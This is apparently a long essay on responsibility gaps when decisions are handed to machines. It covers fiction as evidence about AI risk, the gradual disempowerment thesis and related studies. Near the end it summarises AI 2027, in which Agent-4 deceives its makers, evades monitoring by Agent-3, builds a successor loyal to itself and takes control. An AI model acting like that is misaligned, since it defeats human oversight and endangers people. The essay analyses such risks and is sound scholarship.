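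Matthias's first premise may demand too much knowledge. He himself insisted that a machine which learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, so its maker should expect errors even if he can't foresee a particular one. People blame a drunk driver even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. In his footnotes, Matthias allowed that the lift company might be at fault for selling its lifts without proper warnings, but he treated that as a different matter. He also dismissed statistics because knowing how well 97 per cent of lifts perform guarantees nothing about the next ride. But most judgements of recklessness rest on such statistics. The defence works better for a maker who tested carefully, published the risks and kept them low, because the harm then looks like an ordinary accident.

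Accidents without a culprit are also nothing new. Matthias described a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a twenty-minute delay, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. The law can likewise make a company pay for injuries its product causes, whether or not the company did anything wrong. This settles who pays but leaves the injured person with nobody to resent. Matthias dealt with moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which made the gap look wider than it would be in a country with good compensation rules.

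The weakest premise is that people can't do without learning machines. An office tower could run its lifts on a fixed programme if its tenants accepted longer waits. In another footnote, about a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no pathologist, Matthias wrote that society decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. If so, somebody can answer for that decision, such as a health minister who gave villages the program and the city doctors, even if nobody can answer for one wrong diagnosis. This objection fails when no single body made the choice, as with the competing restaurants in *Manna*.

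The gap therefore narrows a good deal, though it doesn't close. It remains widest where a system is so complicated that nobody can work out afterwards what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what went wrong, and that such an account becomes harder to give as systems become more complex. "The Evitable Conflict" is close to a pure example, since no human can check its Machines. Dickson's story is not an example, because none of his computers learns anything and anybody could have read the cards. In his story, Child dies because the people who understood the mistake had no power to correct it, which would have been just as fatal with paper records.

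### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people rarely leave blame unassigned. The anthropologist Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that it tends to fall on the person nearest the machine at the time, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish thought, the human operator can instead protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

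She developed the idea from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained out. Backup pipes couldn't supply more because somebody had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank was full, so they concluded there was too much water and turned off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

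The operators did make the accident worse, but Elish points out that the story left out the managers and designers. Managers had ignored trouble with the filters for weeks and had told staff to cut corners when testing valves. Designers had built a control room that made it hard to tell what the reactor was doing. But a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error", by which the press meant the operators' error. The President's commission described systemic problems at the plant, yet it also judged that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed.

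Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled. Its angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The manufacturer already knew about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control.

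The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours supervising automated aircraft, and Elish cites research that flying skills fade under these conditions. "The Machine Stops" depicts the same decay, but in aviation, rules also affect who is blamed. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure is counted as the pilot's alone. American rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and these rules have not changed as computers have taken over more of the flying.

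Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer rather than the technicians. The display had shown that no dose had been delivered, so the technicians could not have known otherwise. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software fault. Operators therefore seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public, and when they could see that something was wrong.

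Two accidents and a counterexample can't show how often this happens, and the idea could also be used to excuse an operator who was careless. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking, but police said the safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Both Uber and the driver could have prevented the death, but prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

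In Asimov's "Franchise", the computer Multivac picks Norman Muller, a shop clerk from Indiana, as the only voter in the 2008 presidential election. According to Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013), Multivac already has most of the facts about politics and the economy but can't measure certain vague social influences. To complete its calculation, it asks one representative person questions, such as what he thinks of the price of eggs.

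Muller doesn't choose a candidate or know how his opinion about eggs helps decide the presidency, and he goes home without learning who has won. If the winner turns out to be a disaster, the causes will lie in Multivac's calculation and the judgement of those who programmed it. The politicians who replaced elections with Multivac could have prevented it. But the only name the public knows is Muller's. In an ordinary election, each voter has a tiny share of both the power and the responsibility, whereas Muller carries all the responsibility with almost no power.

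Muller is frightened at first, but ends the day proud of having exercised his country's right to vote. The website Asimov Reviews takes the story as an example of Asimov's paternalism, his belief that well-programmed computers could be kinder about people's futures than people are. That description fits the Machines of "The Evitable Conflict" better than it fits Multivac. Asimov seems to be laughing at Muller's pride, and nothing in the story shows that Multivac picks good presidents. Its election still includes a human being, so everyone can go on calling the country a democracy.

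### The accountability sink

Dan Davies, an economist and former banking regulator, described a different outcome, in which nobody takes the blame. His book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) calls the arrangement that causes this an *accountability sink*. In an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he defined it as an arrangement that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". A person who suffers from the decision therefore has nobody to appeal to.

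The arrangement needn't involve a computer. Working Library's *The Unaccountability Machine* gives the example of a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff to improve its accounts. When a guest arrives and the room isn't ready, the clerk can offer a voucher but not a room. The clerk has no way to tell the executive what the cut has done, and the guest can't reach the executive at all. An accountability sink can form even between two people. 250bpm's *Accountability sinks* describes a couple who agree to wash the dishes in alternate weeks. When one falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it isn't their turn.

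The hotel also shows how an accountability sink and a moral crumple zone can exist together. An angry guest can't reach the executive, so they will probably shout at the clerk.

Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies's rule that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they are able to change it. The hotel clerk can't change the staffing, so it would be unfair to hold the clerk accountable for it. Under the same rule, a manager can avoid accountability by giving up the power to make exceptions, for instance by adopting a policy or installing a system that permits none.

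This gives institutions a reason to delegate that is unrelated to how well the machine decides. An official might hand over a decision simply because it is unpleasant and somebody might complain. Davies told Salon that governments use the bond market this way, presenting their own political choices as forced on them by the market.

He began his book intending to condemn such arrangements, but changed his mind after about a year of writing. A modern economy is too complicated for individuals to make every decision personally, and sometimes a fixed rule is fairer, as when it stops a judge from sentencing people according to mood. He concluded that the trouble starts when people at the bottom can't tell those at the top what a rule is doing to them. The rule then gradually stops fitting reality, and the people at the bottom find it intolerable to be ignored.

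"Computers Don't Argue" fits this account closely. Each office treats the previous office's output as settled fact, which is efficient and usually harmless. Child writes letter after letter, but the replies come from a machine that can only process payments. The governor's pardon is the last chance to alert the people carrying out the sentence to the mistake, and it fails because it has to pass through the same kind of system as the bill. Child needed a way to reach someone with the authority to stop the process before the execution, and finding a culprit would not have given him one.

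In Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), a computer gets the credit for decisions that people made. Earth has defeated Deneb, and the public credits Multivac. Three of the men who ran the war meet in private. John Henderson, the chief programmer, confesses that he altered the incoming data because he couldn't trust it. Max Jablonski then admits that he altered the results because the machine was short of spare parts and technicians and wasn't working properly. Lamar Swift, the executive director, hadn't trusted the results either, and made the final decisions by tossing a coin.

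This isn't a delegation story by the definition used so far, because the men only pretended to hand over their decisions. But it shows why the claim that "the computer decided" deserves suspicion. Matthias worried about harms over which nobody had control, whereas Henderson, Jablonski and Swift had a great deal of control, kept quiet about it, and could have blamed Multivac if Earth had lost. Someone outside the room couldn't have told the two situations apart. Swift's coin is also an accountability sink, and a very simple one, because it settled the question for him and no general could argue with it.

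The characters don't discuss the problems their secrecy creates. Each man thought he was the only one interfering, so none of them could learn from the result whether Multivac gave good advice. Their successors will inherit a machine with an undeserved record of success, and they may actually follow its advice.

### Does a machine character excuse its makers?

A common complaint about such fiction is that it makes the machine the one who acts. Audiences think about Skynet's desire to exterminate humanity and forget the company that built it and the government that bought it. If people thought about real systems the same way, a firm could present its own choices as its software's.

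The complaint fits some stories. At the end of "The Evitable Conflict", Byerley and Calvin discuss at length what the Machines have decided for humanity, and neither suggests that the company that makes them should answer for it. But the complaint fits fiction in general less well, and even some revolt stories blame the makers more than the machine. In *Terminator 2*, the heroes track down the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, and he dies helping them destroy that work. The programmers behind the computer in *This Perfect Day* turn out to be the villains, and the autopilot in *WALL-E* is following an order from the head of a company.

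Defenders of delegation stories can also reply that these stories accuse people directly. Forster, for example, plainly thinks that humanity is to blame for the Machine.

The reply has a weakness, because accusing everybody treats very unequal people alike. Vashti grew up with the Machine and had no say in whether she wanted it, or in the Central Committee's decision to abolish the respirators. If a reader finishes the story thinking mainly about how lazy and foolish she is, she has become a moral crumple zone. The same is true of Aurora in "With Folded Hands", who only accepted a free trial, while Sledge made the irreversible decision. Davies's rule gives a fairer reading of both stories, in which characters deserve blame in proportion to what they could have changed. Sledge then deserves far more blame than Aurora, and the Committee more than Vashti.

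### Does the wording shift the blame?

None of the experiments described here used a delegation story, so none tested whether readers absorb such lessons about responsibility. The closest test of the complaint used non-fiction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined *anthropomorphic* language, which describes a thing as if it were human. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit American residents whose main language was English. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of material, and took a short comprehension test after each article. The researchers excluded those who did badly on the tests, which left 815 people.

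Each participant was randomly assigned one of five packets to read. Four contained neutral explanatory articles about either large language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on shopping and video sites. Each subject had an anthropomorphic version and a plainer version with the same content. The anthropomorphic version on language models said that nobody fully understood how they "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version said that nobody fully understood the mechanisms behind them. The packets on recommendation systems matched the complaint about fiction even more closely. The anthropomorphic version described the systems as strongly influencing what people buy, and the plainer version described companies as using the systems to do so.

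To measure responsibility, the researchers gave people short accounts of an AI system causing harm. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. People ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible, with no ties. Other questions covered loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, safety testing, and whether AI is good or bad for society, for a total of thirteen measures.

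Making companies the subject of the sentence didn't noticeably lead readers to hold them more responsible, and the wording hardly affected their other answers. The researchers used Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, the data favoured no difference between the two versions on twelve of the thirteen measures, including all three rankings of responsibility. The thirteenth, on whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive. The results for each subject separately were less certain. For language models, the data favoured no difference on seven measures and gave weak evidence of a difference on one, again about teachers. For recommendation systems, the data favoured no difference on ten, including the responsibility of the developer and of the AI.

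Another 97 people instead read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, excerpted from three published articles. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society, and the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. But the responsibility they assigned to users and to developers stayed about the same, with factors of 4.8 and 3.3 in favour of no change. The evidence was inconclusive on the AI's own responsibility and, more surprisingly, on loss of control, which one would most expect such warnings to affect.

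The study's evidence on warnings is weaker than its evidence on wording. Hou and colleagues compared the 97 readers' answers before and after reading, without a control group for this comparison, so something other than the warnings could have contributed to the change. The questions about responsibility, control and safety testing also differed before and after, and were arranged the same way for every reader. If the later questions on testing invited more doubt, confidence would have appeared to fall even if the warnings had no effect. The result on AI's effect on society is less affected by this problem, because it rests on a single question and the change was very large.

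The use of rankings also limits what the study can show about the complaint about makers and owners. A reader who came to blame everyone involved more would give the same ranking as before. The three ranks always add up to six, so the AI can move up on average only if the user or the developer moves down. Developer and deployer share one place on the list, so the study can't separate blame for the company that built a system from blame for the business that chose to use it.

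Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words. Those who had read the warnings used more human terms for the chatbot afterwards. The paper calls this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and it calls a slightly larger one weak in the same section. None of the texts was fiction, and each took a single sitting to read. The researchers accept that years of exposure might have an effect that one session doesn't.

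An earlier experiment found that wording did matter. Epstein and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, told people about a picture made with AI and described the AI as either a tool or an agent. The description changed how human the AI seemed and how people divided responsibility between it and the humans involved. The two results are compatible, because Epstein's participants judged the case they had just read about, whereas Hou's read general articles and then judged unrelated incidents. A story might therefore affect whom readers blame for the events in its plot but make little difference to whom they blame when a real chatbot gives bad advice.

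Experiments on blame give some support to both Elish and Davies. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human driver and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the driver. The idea of a moral crumple zone would predict this result, and people responded this way without any news coverage to influence them.

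Bigman and colleagues (2022) studied unfair hiring in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated by gender than when a person did, mainly because they didn't think an algorithm could be prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable, although the company had chosen the algorithm.

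## Can a story be evidence about AI risk?

Asimov invented the mercury shortage at Almaden, and Williamson invented the bank that called in Underhill's loans, so neither event is evidence of how real machines or banks behave. Yet people who argue about AI often cite fiction as if it described real events, and several AI researchers have written fiction to make a point about risk. Whether either use is justified depends on what the story is meant to prove.

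### The case against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, found that when he raised the subject, people mentioned *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argued that this was a mistake even when nobody believed the stories were true. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong traces the phrase *generalization from fictional evidence* to a talk he gave in 2003.

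Yudkowsky's main point is that an author has to choose one version of events. A forecaster can give 30% to one outcome and 20% to another, and admit to knowing little about the rest. Yudkowsky wrote a parody of a novel in that style, whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A whole book like that would be hard to read, so authors pick one weapon. A finished story contains hundreds of such choices, but a short name like *The Matrix* makes them feel like a single possibility.

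He also measured evidence in *bits*, a unit from information theory. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. Suppose a very specific future, such as machines keeping people in capsules, starts at odds of one to 2¹⁰⁰ because events could go in so many other ways. Gathering 98 bits of evidence would raise the odds to one to four, a probability of 20%. Only seven more bits would raise them to 32 to one, or 97%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering that future, and a person who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped the search for that evidence.

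In Yudkowsky's experience, people treat a film like *Terminator* less as prophecy than as the history of some other planet, and ask whether building a very clever AI didn't lead to nuclear war there. As he noted, nobody hid in a fallout shelter on the date of the film's nuclear war. He once made the same mistake himself. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain implants wouldn't make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the man didn't exist. His evidence comes from conversations like these, so it doesn't show how common the habit is. Most of his examples are also stories about AI revolts, but anyone who asks whether people will end up like Vashti in "The Machine Stops" is treating a story as evidence in the same way.

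The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), described a more specific distortion, which he called *good-story bias*. People who learn from films and novels which futures are realistic will overrate those that make good stories. Humanity could die out suddenly and leave no successor. This may be much likelier than heroes driving off an army of robots, but it would be less entertaining to watch. People who suspect the bias in themselves should raise their estimates for dull scenarios and lower them for exciting ones. Bostrom thought this correction might also raise their estimate of the total risk.

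Bostrom's correction for good-story bias makes delegation to AI seem more likely relative to revolt, because a slow loss of influence has no battles in it. But delegation stories have this bias too. Forster's Machine breaks down within Vashti's lifetime, and Underhill and Sledge build a secret weapon, so a reader making the correction should also discount collapses and conspiracies. There is no rule for how large the correction should be, and many dull scenarios are false too. Bostrom offered the premise as a supposition, and he found the research on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

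The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely even though the detail makes it less likely. They asked some students to estimate the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second scenario can't be more probable, because an earthquake is only one possible cause, yet it received higher estimates, averaging 3.1% against 2.2%. Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake when they gave higher estimates for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations than for the break alone. Naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine, and a well-plotted story gives causes for its events.

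The table below divides a typical delegation story into five steps and assumes, purely for illustration, that each is 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance that everything so far has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A machine decides better than people | 80% | 80% |
| People hand decisions to it | 80% | 64% |
| Their own skill fades | 80% | 51% |
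| The proxy parts from what they want | 80% | 41% |
| They can't take the decisions back | 80% | 33% |

A reader may find every page of such a story convincing and still have good reason to think it probably won't happen. Each added detail makes the story less likely. *Manna* gives its takeover an exact town and date, but if a similar takeover did happen, it would almost certainly be in another town and on another date.

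The same arithmetic can mislead a sceptic. The 33% applies only to this route, and a society might lose control in another way, for example without any loss of skill. If the other routes cannot occur together with this one and have a combined chance of 20%, the total is 53%. Each step may also make the others more likely. If the first is 80% likely but each of the other four is 95% likely once the process has started, the chance of the whole chain is 65%. A critic can also make nearly any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a probability below 100%.

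### What a story can establish

A coherent story can refute the claim that an outcome is impossible, even if the story is unlikely. For example, someone might claim that people could never lose control of a machine that doesn't rebel. "The Machine Stops" describes people who have, and if the description contains no contradiction, the claim is too strong. But readers easily mistake a vivid story for a coherent one. Williamson tells them that nobody can tamper with the humanoids' central brain, and they accept this because the plot depends on it, whereas an engineer would want to know how the designer made the brain tamper-proof.

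A story can also expose an assumption hidden in a plan. Sledge's rule of guarding people from harm sounds complete until the humanoids take away Aurora's stove and novels. He had assumed that people want nothing that could hurt them. Once readers notice this assumption, they don't need the story to see that it is wrong, and someone writing rules for a real system can check for it. They can't learn from the story whether their system would act on it.

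"The Whispering Earring" resembles a philosopher's thought experiment. Alexander removed rivals, employers and bad advice, leaving only obedience to a perfect adviser. Readers who still feel that the wearers have lost something learn that their own values give them reasons to object to delegation besides bad advice. But the story is not evidence about what good advice does to a brain, because Alexander invented the wearers' wasted brain tissue.

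Stories might introduce people to dangers they have never experienced. Yudkowsky's paper on cognitive biases describes people who have lived through small floods and assume that floods cannot get any worse. He suggests that people may also underestimate the chance of human extinction because it has never happened. Nobody has lived through a permanent loss of control to machines either, and fiction can at least make people consider the possibility. But they will only encounter the possibilities that authors thought worth writing about, as Yudkowsky himself had complained.

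### The thesis of gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that something like a delegation story could really happen. Economies, cultures and governments give people some of what they want partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think people's influence comes more from the less obvious fact that none of these systems can run without human work. If AI does the work, people lose that influence, even if no AI system seeks power and each does what its owner asks.

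| System | Why it serves people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want | Income stops flowing to workers, and AI makes more of the spending decisions |
| Culture | Ideas need human hosts, so those that ruin their hosts tend to die out | AI creates and spreads ideas without human hosts |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | AI provides the revenue, the force and the administration |

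In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. When a company replaces its staff with AI, they lose the wages through which they influenced what other companies make. Before that happens, firms and workers may stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which makes it harder to do without AI later.

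The closest precedent for a state that relies on AI is a country that lives on oil money. Its government depends less on taxes from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Automation could make a government still less dependent on its people. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who might refuse orders that AI systems in their place might obey. A government that could predict every protest would also have little to fear from protests.

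Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer secure basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that fixing a problem in one system puts more strain on another. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on the state for their income when it no longer needed their taxes.

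Most of the mechanisms in the stories reappear in this argument: AI does the work better, anyone who holds back loses to competitors, and institutions pursue growth or efficiency as proxies for what people want. *Manna* comes closest, because its workers keep their skills and lose their bargaining power. But the argument doesn't depend on a single Machine or a badly written rule like Sledge's, and it has little to do with people becoming lazy or forgetful.

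The resemblance is weak support for the thesis, because the stories and the argument share some of their sources. Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier essays by Paul Christiano and Scott Alexander, who wrote two of the six stories compared above. Some research on the subject also uses fiction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, presents the gradual version as a short story. In it, governments sign agreements to limit automation, but any country that cheats gains a decisive advantage. People don't revolt because houses get cheaper, AI makes entertainment they love, and most of those who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. This is a delegation story without characters, and as with *Manna*, each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

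A loss of influence must also be permanent to count as a catastrophe on the scale these researchers have in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. *WALL-E* meets only the first condition, because its humans regain control. A fiction writer can simply state that people have no way to regain their influence, but a researcher has to argue that every possible way would fail.

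*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) attempts part of that argument with a formal model. In the model, people can keep the resources they need as long as an AI would lose more by taking them than it would gain. Its gain is the share of all resources that people need. Its loss is the value of its dependence on people plus the damage a conflict would do to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that people need 10% of all resources, the AI's dependence on them is worth 8%, and a conflict would do damage worth 5%. The AI would lose 13% to gain 10%, so people are safe. If the value of its dependence falls to 3%, it would lose only 8%, and people are no longer safe.

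In the model, even an enormous AI economy might not spare people a small share, because they still need land, food and energy, and an AI that wants the same things can outbid them. The model includes exceptions. Laws that still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage would protect them, and so might an AI, or a group of people controlling it, that cared enough about everyone else. Like a thought experiment, a theorem can show what follows from its assumptions but not that they will hold.

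### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, raised the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he described as very rough notes. Even if wages vanish, he wrote, people will still own the companies, the land and the computers, and AI can invest the proceeds for them. He added that governments could heavily tax any money that AI systems somehow earned, and that people with money would still decide which books, films and ideas succeed, whether humans or AI produced them.

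Davidson accepted that ordinary citizens might lose out badly, but he doubted that *everyone* would. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems were honest with them, they would learn that they were about to lose control, and they are a small enough group to agree to stop it. He concluded that the convincing versions of the thesis involve either AI systems that don't do what people want or a small group of people ending up with all the power. He guessed that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI does what it should is about ten times less likely than either of those.

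Defenders of the thesis reply that ownership depends on the state enforcing it. A worker who loses her savings today can earn more, but she couldn't if nobody needed her labour. They also doubt that consumers control culture, since culture shapes what consumers want. People may also keep formal power after losing real power. British tax officials still collect money in the King's name, though he has hardly any say in how the government spends it. But this example supports the thesis less than it seems to, because English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than gradual drift. Parliament fought one king and beheaded him in 1649, and another fled in 1688.

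*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, offers the more familiar reassurance that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit had already described this kind of answer in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), where he observed that experts on one system tend to count on another to keep people in charge. States can regulate the economy, culture can influence the state, and money can shape culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but they all fail if every system needs people less. Whether that will happen is disputed, so his argument shows that the reassurance is incomplete but not that it is wrong.

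In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different, sociological criticism. He complains that in such scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster with no serious opposition. Real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the danger has arrived. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' fear alone can bring down a sound bank. A widespread belief that AI was about to make people irrelevant could likewise cause an upheaval well before any AI could make them so.

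Jedlička's criticism applies at least as strongly to the fiction. Forster's story depends on Vashti being complacent, and only Vonnegut has the displaced workers rise up. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. But they don't show that it would, and Jedlička is right that history has many abrupt reversals that a forecaster extending current trends would have missed. His objection makes the thesis less certain but not impossible, and a violent backlash wouldn't necessarily leave ordinary people with more influence.

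Davidson also asked whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He thinks that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to let a trustworthy AI make decisions could be a grave mistake. This is Susan Calvin's position in "The Evitable Conflict", with the added condition that somebody first establishes that the AI deserves the trust. Davidson also argued that a slow process gives people time to notice and respond. Christiano designed his story to test that hope. Its characters notice and respond but still fail, because Christiano chose that outcome.

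### What researchers have measured

The thesis is about whole societies over decades, so no experiment can test it directly. Researchers can check whether people defer to AI on things that matter to them and whether they lose skills by doing so, which are earlier steps in the process it describes.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, with the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

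Some of the cases resemble "The Whispering Earring". One group of users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sometimes more than a hundred times in a conversation. Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and the number of hours to wait, and they appeared to send the messages almost unchanged. Other users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Unlike the wearers in Alexander's story, some people regretted following the advice, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

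Users gave the potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use ratings of this kind to train chatbots, but here a good rating seems to be a poor proxy for whether the conversation did the user good. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes only from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so a change in who gave feedback could explain it.

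The study measured the *potential* for harm in single transcripts and usually couldn't show what people did next. Two of its four authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* and the other two work at Anthropic, so they had a stake in both that paper's thesis and the company's product. Their definition deliberately leaves out most loss of skill, since a sailor who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less able to live by his values.

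Medicine provides better evidence on skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is a fall of 6 points within months, while the invented example of skill decay above assumed a loss of 5 points a year, though this share isn't a measure of accuracy. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may account for some of the fall.

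In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and randomly assigned half to use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and weren't significantly faster at the tasks. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code. The developers who used AI failed to learn a new skill rather than losing one they already had, so they are closer to the research director in "The Evitable Conflict" than to Forster's characters.

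These results make the early steps of a delegation story more believable than the stories could, but they are much less informative about the later steps. The Polish doctors could presumably regain their skills with practice, and nothing in the studies stopped people from making their own decisions again.

### *AI 2027*, a story offered as a forecast

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of the near future. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Alexander wrote "The Whispering Earring". Unlike most fiction, *AI 2027* came with supporting forecasts on computing power, the pace of research, security and the goals that AI systems might develop. The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would follow from the last, and discarded early drafts and started again. They also ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took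 comments from more than a hundred people.

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, first hands over its own research to AI. Its AI agents write code and later run experiments, and by mid-2027 most of its human researchers can no longer contribute much. The company also uses AI for supervision, with an older system, Agent-3, monitoring the more capable Agent-4. When Agent-3 finds signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop, with a Chinese rival only months behind.

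*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor to be loyal to it. Officials come to rely on the successor's advice, and it gains control of factories and weapons before killing almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems that people can understand better. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control the most powerful technology in history, an outcome Davidson thought more likely than everyone losing power.

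Jedlička groups *AI 2027* with accounts in which AI seizes control rapidly. The first ending is indeed a revolt, since people would have kept their lives and much of their power if the machines had obeyed. But in most of the plot before it, people delegate decisions to AI under competitive pressure, as in Christiano's story.

The title *AI 2027* encourages readers to make the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman described, because it presents a long chain of events as a single dated event. Its authors later explained that 2027 was the single year they considered most likely when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can easily differ from the median. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will more likely than not come after 2028.

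Because the story includes dates and numbers, people can check it, which nobody can do with "The Machine Stops". In early 2026, the authors graded its predictions for 2025. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but estimated very roughly that measurable progress had gone at 65% of the speed in the story. For example, they had expected AI agents to score 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, and the best result by that summer was about 75%. If everything after publication happened at that slower rate, an event that the story places in December 2027 would happen in about May 2029.

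The grade was a self-assessment, though the published result was partly unfavourable. It also covers only the opening of the story, with its clumsy AI assistants and expensive data centres, which many other forecasters expected too. Agent-4's deception and the committee's vote come later, and the events of 2025 provide little evidence about either.

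## How can a story change what its audience believes?

A story can be poor evidence and still change people's minds. Psychologists have proposed several explanations. People may become too absorbed in a story to argue with it. Years of similar stories may shape their picture of the world. One vivid scene may come to mind whenever they judge a risk. A story may also make a remote danger feel like part of their own lives. Researchers have tested these ideas mostly with stories about health, crime, prejudice and the environment. Experiments with stories about AI are much rarer, and the experiments described below all use stories about other subjects.

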